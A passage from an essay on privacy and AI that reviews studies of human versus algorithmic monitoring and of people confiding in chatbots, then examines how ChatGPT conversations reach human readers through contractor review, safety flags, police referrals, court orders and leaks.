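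People may also care whether they can do anything about a mistake. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride as exercise. Someone who wears it for her own benefit can ignore the error, but someone who needs the exercise to qualify for cheaper insurance may not be able to. The students on Zoom were in a similar position, and one complained that the AI monitor "went off" when people were just trying to think. By contrast, three of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments let people choose their tracker or their job, or made the smartwatch optional. But choice can't be the full explanation either, because people still preferred software in the two experiments where they imagined having no choice.

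People seem to fear that a person will think badly of them and that a machine will misunderstand them in a way they can't correct. Software relieves the first fear but adds the second, which probably grows when the result affects their pay and they can't appeal. This explanation fits both sets of experiments, but it remains a guess because neither team varied the chance to appeal.

### Workplaces, roads and homes

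Newer studies give the guess some support but do not settle it. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that workers' reactions depend partly on whether they think an algorithm judges their work out of context. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, questioning the same people in three waves. The results suggest that the fear of being misunderstood matters outside the laboratory, but a survey cannot establish cause as well as an experiment can.

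*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), an experiment on dishonesty, recommends clearer rules about monitoring, so that people see an electronic system as replacing human surveillance rather than adding to it. Clear rules would also make mistakes easier to challenge. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digital workplaces, reports that electronic monitoring is associated with lower job satisfaction and more stress, and concludes that the important question is whether workers experience it as controlling or supportive. Its comparison of algorithms with people closely matches Schlund and Zitek's findings, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

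People also seem to prefer human observers on the road. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, surveyed 601 people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic camera system: one in which human operators watched the footage, one in which AI analysed it and officers acted on the results, and one that also displayed offenders' faces and names on roadside screens. People in all three regions liked the human operators best and the public shaming least, though Chinese respondents accepted both AI systems more readily than Europeans and Americans did.

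However, the survey varied more than who was observing. The human operators watched for accidents and notified whoever had to deal with them, while the AI also caught people breaking rules and identified information about them. A respondent could prefer the operators because they would miss her jaywalking. This is a real difference between people and machines, but it concerns what they can do to someone rather than how it feels to be watched by them.

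The same device can also seem different depending on who controls it. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain who lived with smart cameras and speakers both at work and at home. In their employers' houses, AI features such as behaviour analysis intensified the surveillance, and the workers had little say in how the devices were set up. At home they had more control, but they still worried about how long companies kept their data. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but they suggest that a nanny's objection to a camera in the nursery may have more to do with who owns it than with whether software analyses the pictures.

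### When feelings and harms come apart

In the most relevant experiment for Case E, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), participants had to make a virtual iron pickaxe, and either a human manager or a working AI system scored them and set their pay. The AI scored them more harshly and paid them 40 per cent less, so their loss was real. People's sense of fairness depended much less on how far their score fell short of their own assessment under the AI than under human managers.

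So a machine can cost people money without provoking the complaints that a person would. The participants may not have taken the AI's low scores as an insult, or may have seen no point in resenting a program. Either way, people's sense of unfairness would be a poor guide to how much they lost. Ana, likewise, might type more freely because she expects no judgment from software, and then pay more for insurance without connecting the two. Raveendhran and Fast warn that people may accept intrusive tracking too easily when no human seems to be involved. An insurer therefore could not defend itself by showing that its customers felt comfortable.

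No experiment here reproduces Case B, because in all of them the monitoring produced feedback or a decision, or the company kept the data. The nearest is the badge whose data software analysed only for the wearer's benefit, and people still rated it just 3.28 out of 7. They may have disliked the monitoring itself or doubted the promise about how the company would use the data. To find out, researchers would have to convince participants that a program would delete everything and do nothing with it, and then check whether they behaved as they do when alone.

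If people act differently because a machine is observing them, whether that is a privacy harm depends on what they give up. A driver who brakes when a sign shows her speed has lost nothing she could reasonably complain about. A student quoted by Schlund and Zitek had more reason to complain. Software monitored her exams for signs of cheating, and she said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She gave up innocent movements because she was afraid the software would flag them as cheating.

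Calo's category of subjective harm covers this student as long as she feels anxious. After a year of such exams, though, she might sit still out of habit and no longer feel anxious. She would still be no freer to move, so it seems better to count the restriction as a harm as well as the anxiety. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whom Calo quotes, worries that constant monitoring has a similar effect on ideas, pushing people's choices "toward the bland and the mainstream".

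In Case B, Ana might delete the sentence about her drinking before she sends the message because she thinks somebody could read it. On most accounts she has kept her privacy, but her mistaken belief has harmed her, because she does not get the advice she wanted. The company could prevent this by giving her good evidence that nobody can read what she types. If she holds back because the chatbot itself seems like a person, that evidence would not help, and the company would do better to make the chatbot seem less human.

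## What people tell chatbots and what they tell people

Ana might leave out the sentence about her drinking whether she is typing to a chatbot or talking to a counsellor. People who design medical software often assume that she would be more open with the chatbot, because a machine will not think badly of her. Psychologists have tested this by studying self-disclosure, which means revealing personal facts or feelings to another party. People who confide in a chatbot choose what to reveal, unlike the people in the monitoring experiments.

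In some experiments, one group talks to a person and another to a program. In others, everyone has the same conversation, but only some believe they are talking to a person. Researchers also measure different things, such as how afraid people feel, whom they would choose to talk to, and what they write.

### An interviewer with a hidden operator

One early experiment varied both whether people believed a human was controlling their interviewer and whether one actually was. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She asked where they came from and how well they slept, and she nodded and sympathised when they answered. The researchers told some people that she was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room was controlling her and could see and hear them. Regardless of what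 people had been told, a hidden person chose her words in some interviews and a program chose them in the rest.

Gratch and colleagues told participants that either a computer or a person was controlling the virtual woman they talked to. After excluding failed sessions and anyone who did not believe what they were told, the study had 154 people. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on a questionnaire) and did less to make themselves look good than those who thought a person was in control. Whether a person was actually in control made no clear difference to either result. One participant who knew about the operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

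These results concern what people felt, and people might still have revealed the same things. But a related article, also led by Gale Lucas, found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was listening, according to USC Today. As early as 1973, researchers had found that patients answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly when a computer asked them. The psychologists Weisband and Kiesler later suggested that people who answer a computer have "an illusion of privacy", as if their words disappeared into the machine.

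Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) studied whether people benefit as much from confiding in a chatbot as in a person. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they randomly assigned people to talk about their feelings or about facts. Some participants thought their partner was a chatbot and others a person, but only the label differed. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of companion chatbots, reports that the 98 participants benefited as much from confiding in the supposed chatbot as in the person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. But with about 25 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between chatbot and person.

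### Embarrassing facts

Being less afraid of a chatbot does not always make people more open with it. *Digital Confessions* (Croes and Antheunis, 2024) compared conversations with a person and with a chatbot, each showing either more or less empathy. The 286 participants feared the chatbot's judgment less but trusted the person more, and they rated what they had disclosed as equally intimate in both cases. Only how anonymous people felt had a direct effect on intimacy. Fear and trust had none, which is evidence against the idea that they cancelled each other out. This suggests that Ana would say more if she thought nobody could tell who she was, whether a person or a program was reading.

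The choice between a person and a machine seems to matter more when the facts are embarrassing. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments on professional advice by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In the first, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that it came from unavoidable medical bills, others from frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser, unless the cause was embarrassing.

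The second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers seemed. Participants would choose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough.

In the third, people wrote to a human or an AI adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own, and were paid more if they disclosed more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33 per cent of the time with the human, but only 15 per cent with the AI. This fits Elliott and Soifer's theory that privacy matters because we care how others see us. Someone who explains that her debts date from a difficult year is trying to influence what the adviser thinks of her.

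An older study by Pickard, Roster and Chen (2016) found a similar pattern. According to a summary in *Better Data from AI Users*, people preferred animated interviewers for more sensitive topics and human ones for less sensitive topics.

The largest of these projects suggests that people differ a good deal. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,951 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63 and 76 per cent chose the AI, depending on the study. On average, people expected the stranger to be more judgmental than the AI (d = 0.71) and the AI to be slightly better at keeping a secret (d = 0.17). But those who chose the stranger expected no more judgment from a human than from an AI, and thought the human would be better at keeping a secret.

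In two of the three studies, participants then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. People who talked to a stranger found them much less judgmental than they had expected. People who talked to the AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but the difference was less than half as large. The strangers had been told to be supportive, so Ana could hardly count on the same kindness from her colleagues. Still, people seem to prefer a machine partly because they overestimate how harshly another person would judge them.

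### Experiments that favour people

Other experiments found that people open up more to a human, or to something they believe is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students exchange written answers to personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers were all prepared in advance, either by real students or by a Google language model playing fictional students. In the second of two studies, the researchers also varied whether they described the partner as a human or an AI.

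When their partner was labelled "human", participants felt closer to the language model than to the real students. This is probably because the model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, according to a count by Kleinert and colleagues, although the model had no personal life to describe. When their partner was labelled "AI", participants felt less close to it and wrote shorter replies.

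In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots about topics such as health, work and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People again wrote more to the supposed human, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. But they used more emotional language with D12 and found it slightly friendlier, according to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025).

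Two recent studies of mental health care more directly contradict the idea that patients prefer to confess to a machine. *Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments and interviews about screening for mental illness. Participants consistently found a chatbot more judgmental than a human professional, although the two conversations were identical. This made them less willing to use the service, confide in it or follow its advice.

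Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a consultation that ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. Willingness to disclose was highest with a doctor in the room (4.78), lower with a doctor online (4.23) and lowest with a chatbot (3.85). People did not feel less inhibited with the chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance. Participants in the online doctor group also mostly agreed that the messages they read had come from a machine (5.12 out of 7), so many of them may have thought they were dealing with a machine too.

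### Why the results differ

The table lists these results by topic and by what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Topic | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Health, including symptoms | Fear of judgment | Lower under the "computer" label |
| Croes and Antheunis | Intimate conversation | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
| So, Sussman and Yang, 1 | Imagined problems such as debt | Choice of adviser | AI if embarrassing, otherwise a person |
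| So, Sussman and Yang, 3 | Participants' own embarrassing problems | Attempts to justify oneself | Fewer with AI |
| Shi and colleagues | A recent emotional experience | Choice of listener | Mostly AI |
| Kleinert and colleagues, 2 | Increasingly personal questions | Closeness, length of replies | Higher under the "human" label |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Health, work, goals | Number of words | Higher under the "human" label |
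| Raimi and colleagues | Mental health screening | Perceived judgment | Chatbot seemed more judgmental |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined question about hallucinations | Willingness to disclose | Highest with a doctor in the room |

Embarrassment explains part of the pattern, since people turn to the machine for frivolous debts but not for medical bills. It can't explain the whole pattern, because mental illness is also embarrassing and studies of it have produced conflicting results. The results may differ because the studies compared the machine with different kinds of people. The human in Gratch's experiment was an unknown colleague in another room, and in Shi's it was a stranger. In Raimi's and Alsaad's, it was a professional, who has probably heard more embarrassing things, has a duty of confidentiality and may be able to help. A chatbot could easily seem safer than a stranger but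 worse than a doctor, though this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared it with both.

The word "judgmental" also has two meanings. Raimi's participants complained that the chatbot rushed to judgment without fully grasping their problem. This is less like the contempt or pity that people fear from other people than the fear of being misunderstood, which may explain why students disliked an AI monitor. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that people who disclosed deeply to AI tended to feel that it understood them and was not evaluating them. The study does not establish whether these feelings caused the disclosure or followed from it. If they caused it, a chatbot that does not seem to understand would lose much of its advantage. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) suggests that chatbots could encourage disclosure by showing their reasoning or admitting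 uncertainty.

The choice of measure also matters, because a long answer is not always a frank one. Someone who spends three sentences explaining why her debts were not really her fault has written more than someone who admits to them, but she has not revealed more about what happened. People may therefore write less to a machine partly because they don't feel the need to defend themselves. They may also be less interested in talking to it, which is how Kleinert and colleagues explain the shorter replies in their study.

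What people say they would reveal may also differ from what they do reveal. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, observed what 222 people told chatbots that varied in how human they seemed. Trust in the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose. Worries about privacy made them disclose less, but this effect was weaker when the information was highly sensitive. Perhaps people with a serious problem need help enough to mention it despite their worries.

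### What easier disclosure is good for

When people find a machine easier to talk to, the benefits can be large. A doctor can't treat a symptom that the patient hides, and an adviser can't prevent another debt without knowing what caused the first. Having the option of an AI adviser may also lead people to seek help when they would otherwise be too embarrassed to ask anyone.

Soldiers have a more practical reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress, because the health assessment they fill in after a deployment goes into their records and could affect their careers. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tested a virtual interviewer as an alternative. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the interviewer helped people disclose their symptoms, though the first of the two studies had only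 29 active-duty participants. Some of the effect may come from who will see the answers, which also differs between an official form and a research interview.

Confiding in a machine can also make people feel better. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. Their moods improved after the conversations, and over time they became less lonely and told the robot more. It also mentions a study in which people in a bad mood benefited more from telling a robot about it than from writing in a journal. A journal doesn't judge people either, so the robot's replies probably explain some of the difference, which makes it harder to think of a chatbot as a kind of notebook.

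In one study, employees preferred AI counsellors to human ones for talking about stress or anxiety, according to *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*. That could help Ana a lot, as long as her employer cannot read the transcripts.

People who find it easier to confide in machines may also confide less in other people. Shi and colleagues assigned participants to a five-minute conversation with either an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with it came to prefer AI more, and people less, for such conversations. The five-minute conversations suggest that people avoid human listeners because they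 expect more judgment than they would receive. If so, those who always confide in a chatbot may never learn that people would judge them less than they expect.

### Friends who might gossip and companies that keep records

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. The interviews help explain whose judgment people are avoiding when they confide in chatbots. Chiu and Foote used the communication researcher Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which is privacy from other individuals such as friends and family, and vertical privacy, which is privacy from companies and states.

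The users felt that what they said was safe from people they knew, because their companions had no contact with anyone else in their lives and so could not gossip. One said of her Replika that there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". In that respect, the companions resemble Stanley's ideal confidant, who is cut off from the rest of one's life. But the app's maker can store a conversation and pass it on. Another user said, "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns."

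Some users did not worry about the company, either because they trusted it or because they thought their data too unimportant to matter. Several were more afraid that it would lose their conversations than that it would learn too much. Many took precautions, such as giving a false name or withholding photographs. One felt that plain text could not really be traced back to her, though language models can sometimes recognise a writer's style.

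For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all thought its empathy was simulated, but almost all also said they told it more when it seemed empathetic. One thought he could share more because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. Another felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot worked out reasons for their feelings that they had not mentioned. Such an inference might breach contextual integrity, but this user welcomed it and became more willing to open up.

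Most of the participants did nothing to protect their privacy, though about half wanted to know who had access to their conversations. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their data. This doesn't obviously follow, because a company can train a chatbot to sound kind without changing how it stores what people type. The assumption makes more sense with people, since a friend who listens sympathetically often keeps secrets too.

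We can't tell how common any of these attitudes are from 15 companion users and 21 people selected for having felt empathy from a chatbot. But they show that someone can feel safe from her friends and uneasy about the company during the same conversation. A questionnaire that measures only whether Ana feels judged will miss her unease about the company.

### Feeling less observed and being less observed

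Users feel less observed by chatbots than by people, but Gratch's experiment shows why this doesn't mean that chatbots observe them less. Some of the people who thought they were talking to a computer had a hidden operator, who was listening to them and choosing the replies. They were no more afraid of judgment than people who really were talking to a program. Others believed in an operator who did not exist, and were more afraid although only a program was responding to them. In both cases, their fear depended on a false belief about whether there was an operator.

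People can feel unobserved even when they know that someone may read what they write. Gratch and colleagues mention a survey method in which people seal their written answers in an envelope so that the interviewer never sees them. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that somebody will open the envelope later. They seem to mind being judged in the moment more than having their answers read afterwards. Ana could therefore understand a notice that staff may look at her messages and still feel alone with the chatbot.

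Users are often right about horizontal privacy, because a chatbot normally can't tell Ana's sister or her friends what she said. If those are the people whose opinion she cares about, she has lost less privacy than if she had confided in someone who knows them. She would be wrong only if she concluded that nobody could read the conversation.

Feeling safe can also increase the loss of privacy, because people who feel safe say more. Suppose Ana would tell a counsellor one page about her drinking but would tell a chatbot ten. If there is a one-in-five chance that an employee of the chatbot's maker reads all ten, then a person reads two pages on average, compared with the one page the counsellor is certain to hear. The chatbot exposes her less only if that chance is below one in ten. A lower chance of being read therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, though pages are a crude measure of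 privacy, and an employee who doesn't know who Ana is may matter less to her than the counsellor does.

In research by So, Sussman and Yang, people described an embarrassing problem to either an AI adviser or a human one. Those who wrote to the AI felt less need to justify themselves, but the same two human reviewers read and scored what both groups wrote. One of the researchers, So, says that companies must be open about how they use what customers tell an AI, and that the AI loses its appeal if customers worry that a person will eventually see what they wrote. If a company lets its staff read conversations and tells customers so, they may tell it less. If it keeps quiet, they will tell it more, but partly because they are mistaken about who reads their conversations.

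## How information given to a machine reaches people

Downstream human access is a person's later reading of information first given to a machine. For example, Ana may confide in a chatbot, and a person may read the conversation a minute or a year later. Such access matters on most accounts of privacy, and most of all on Posner's and Macnish's. If only a person's reading counts, how much privacy Ana loses depends entirely on who reads the conversation afterwards.

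The table lists the main routes for ChatGPT, the chatbot made by OpenAI.

| Route | Who reads | Trigger | What OpenAI removes first | What users can find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and training review | Contractors and some staff | OpenAI selects the chat, and the user has not opted out | The username and, if the software works, other personal details | A clause on a help page |
| Safety review | Trained staff, then sometimes police | Software detects a possible plan to hurt someone | Nothing that police would need to find the user | Published policies, but few figures |
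| Legal demands | Police, or lawyers in a lawsuit | A court order or an official request | Depends on the demand | Totals of government requests |
| Leaks | Potentially anyone | Theft, carelessness or a misunderstood link | Only what it had already removed | Often nothing until afterwards |
| Sale and new uses | Depends on the use | A business decision | Depends on the use | The policy in force at the time |

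### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) relied on leaked internal documents, real users' prompts and an interview with someone who works with them. The contractors can see whole conversations. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them, for example by making the chatbot less inclined to flatter its users.

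According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting, reviewers check whether ChatGPT has answered the question and look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". They also apply a rule against posing as a person, under which ChatGPT may write that it found some information but not that "as a chef" it likes a certain dish. So people are reading private conversations partly to make the chatbot sound less like a person. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

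Even on the access account, Ana loses some privacy to the contractor, because nobody can judge whether ChatGPT answered her well without understanding what she asked. She probably fears other readers more than a bored contractor who is counting emojis.

She loses less privacy if the contractor can't tell who she is. OpenAI hides usernames from the reviewers and first runs the text through a program called Privacy Filter, which tries to remove personal information. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The company admitted to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers can also see, above the prompt, a summary of the user's "memories", the things ChatGPT has retained from earlier conversations. The summary sometimes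 shows what she has used the chatbot for and where she may live.

These conversations are therefore pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because the details left after the name is removed may still identify someone. Suppose Ana mentions that she is the only night pharmacist in a small coastal town. A filter that looks for names and addresses might leave that sentence in, and a reviewer who grew up nearby could recognise her.

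Users routinely ask ChatGPT to keep a secret, according to Tech Times UK. ChatGPT can agree, but unlike a human confidant, it can't guarantee secrecy, because it doesn't control which conversations OpenAI sends to reviewers.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI replied only after the story came out, pointing to a help page. Someone who works with users' prompts told 404 Media that users probably have no idea, and would not "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

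### The clause on the help page

This information is available to anyone who looks for it. *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* lists four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may read what users type: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a problem with the product, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, logs every access and trains its staff in privacy. An earlier version of the page had the same clause, so OpenAI did not add it in response to the September reports.

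The page also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". This is sensible advice, but many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and few could do that without entering such information.

Two users soon filed a proposed class action in the United States. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI can point to its help page, but the users can reply that a clause hardly anyone reads does not amount to consent, especially when the product feels like a private conversation.

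European law may be stricter. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the duty to inform people about a transfer of their data applies before the transfer, and that courts should judge that duty from the point of view of the organisation that collected the data. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell European users about the transfer when it collected their conversations, even if a contractor in North America could not work out who wrote them. If so, a company that removes names must still explain who will read the rest of the text.

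Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to 404 Media that, like OpenAI, it uses human review to improve its models. It said that this applies to users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. But ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's terms as allowing it to train models on users' material "unless you opt out". Both statements could be accurate, since training and human review are different things, but a user who has never opened the settings might struggle to work out which of them applies to her.

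Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that they may see some on projects to personalise its AI. That exception is hard to avoid, because a reviewer has to know something about a person to judge whether a reply suits her.

### What opting out changes

On personal accounts, ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that a user can turn it off and keep her chat history. Staff may then no longer read her chats to improve the model, but they may still read them to investigate abuse, fix a problem or deal with a legal matter.

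The opt-out has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. If Ana clicks thumbs down because the advice about her drinking was useless, OpenAI may train on everything she typed before it. The opt-out also doesn't cover sessions in some programmes for sensitive work, such as one for cybersecurity.

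Temporary chats stay out of the user's history and out of training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. OpenAI removes ordinary chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes them, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. So if Ana deletes her message, OpenAI may still have a copy that was already unlinked from her name.

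By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from business ChatGPT accounts, while people with personal accounts have to opt out in the settings. But an employer may have its own rules about who can see employees' chats, and Ana would probably mind more if her manager read about her drinking than if a contractor on another continent did.

### Safety flags and the police

Safety review is a separate route that does not involve the contractors on Project Lily. Gizmodo reported that when software detects that someone may be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, who can alert the police to an imminent threat. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of users who write about hurting themselves and to direct them to help.

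Real threats are hard for the software to identify because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges, people also write about violence when they discuss the news or history, invent stories, or feel frightened or angry. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, but a user need not have named a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review flagged material in context, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

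Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or whether the number was rising. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

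Messages typed to a chatbot can reach police in another country. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested him, and he spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could have misread him, because a message that looks like a plan on its own may look different as an answer to the chatbot's question.

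OpenAI has also faced heavy criticism for not alerting the police before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had banned the alleged shooter's account the previous June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police (quoted in Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so. OpenAI denies the allegation. British Columbia has since sued the company too, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

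These lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to refer more users to the police, while the lawsuit about "strangers" gives it a reason to let fewer people read chats. The company can't fully satisfy both sets of critics, but a more accurate filter could let it address one set's concerns without adding to the other's.

OpenAI reports sexual abuse of children far more often than it reports threats of violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) between January and June 2026. A report may include the illegal material and information about both the user and the child, and NCMEC reviews it and sends it to the police, as OpenAI explained in its report for the first half of 2025. The company can send several reports about one user, so the number of users reported is probably smaller.

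### How many harmless chats people read to find a dangerous one

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to answer this, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose users have 100 million chats, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
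| Not flagged | 10 | about 99,989,900 | about 99,989,910 |
| All chats | 100 | 99,999,900 | 100,000,000 |

If reviewers read everything the filter flags, they read about 10,090 chats, with about 111 harmless ones for each dangerous one. The ratio is this high because dangerous chats are rare, as terrorists are in Müller's argument.

Catching more of the dangerous chats hardly changes this. A filter that caught all 100 would flag only ten more. Flagging fewer harmless chats helps much more. If a second, more careful program checked the flagged chats and dismissed nine out of ten false alarms but no dangerous chats, people would read about 1,090 chats, 8 per cent of them dangerous. If a person's reading takes away more privacy than a machine's, this is a reason to let machines read more closely, because a program that recognizes that Ana is joking about strangling her boss can dismiss her chat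 before a person reads it.

If each harmless chat has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm that sends it to a human reader, someone who has 1,000 such chats a year has a chance of about 10 per cent that a person will read at least one of them. In practice, a crime novelist, or a woman describing her violent husband's threats, would set off the filter far more often than someone who asks for recipes. The woman may also have the most to fear if the wrong person reads her chat.

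Whether this loss of privacy is justified depends on what the 90 dangerous chats would have led to. If reading 10,000 harmless ones prevented even one murder, many people would accept it, probably including many of those whose chats the reviewers read. But they would need to know roughly how many harmless chats reviewers read and how much harm this prevents, and they can't work that out from a count of referrals alone.

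### Police requests, lawsuits and privilege

A company's rules about who may read a chat don't bind a court. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about users, and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with more than 900 million users.

A private lawsuit can affect far more people. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's models can allegedly reproduce its articles word for word. On 13 May 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs of ChatGPT's output that might be relevant. Willison (2025) explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and output that business customers received through OpenAI's programming interface, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

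Someone who had chosen a temporary chat that spring would have expected OpenAI to delete her messages within a month. Although neither she nor OpenAI had changed anything, the order put her in something like Case C, where the company stores a message that somebody could later read. A company can keep a promise to delete messages only if the law allows it to. OpenAI fought the order and says it restored users' ability to delete their chats.

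The newspaper also wanted to see conversations. According to OpenAI, it first demanded 1.4 billion private chats and then 20 million, hoping to find people who had used ChatGPT to get round its paywall. OpenAI objected that most of these users had no connection with the case. The objection is fair, though OpenAI also had an interest in resisting because the chats might have helped its opponent. With the other routes, someone usually reads a user's chats because of something about her account or message, but here lawyers could receive them because of a dispute between two companies over newspaper articles.

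Under legal privilege, courts normally can't make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence, and many legal systems also give some protection to conversations with doctors and therapists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that ChatGPT users can't count on similar protection. He said in July 2025 that if someone discusses her "most sensitive stuff" with ChatGPT and a lawsuit follows, "we could be required to produce that". Smith (2025) reports in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* that he also called this "very screwed up".

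If Ana were fighting for custody of her children, her husband's lawyer might ask for her chats about drinking. If she had said the same things to a therapist, they might be privileged, and the lawyer might not be able to get them. This difference is odd if the law protects therapy so that people can speak frankly and get help, because Ana had the same purpose in typing to the chatbot. But a therapist's privilege comes with training and professional duties, and a company that wanted the same protection for its chatbot could reasonably be required to accept similar duties.

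### Leaks and new uses

The Project Lily story is itself an example of a leak. 404 Media saw real users' prompts, so somebody with access had evidently passed them on, even though OpenAI logs access and binds its contractors to confidentiality. The journalists used the prompts to tell users something they had good reason to know, but the people who wrote them had not agreed to that use either.

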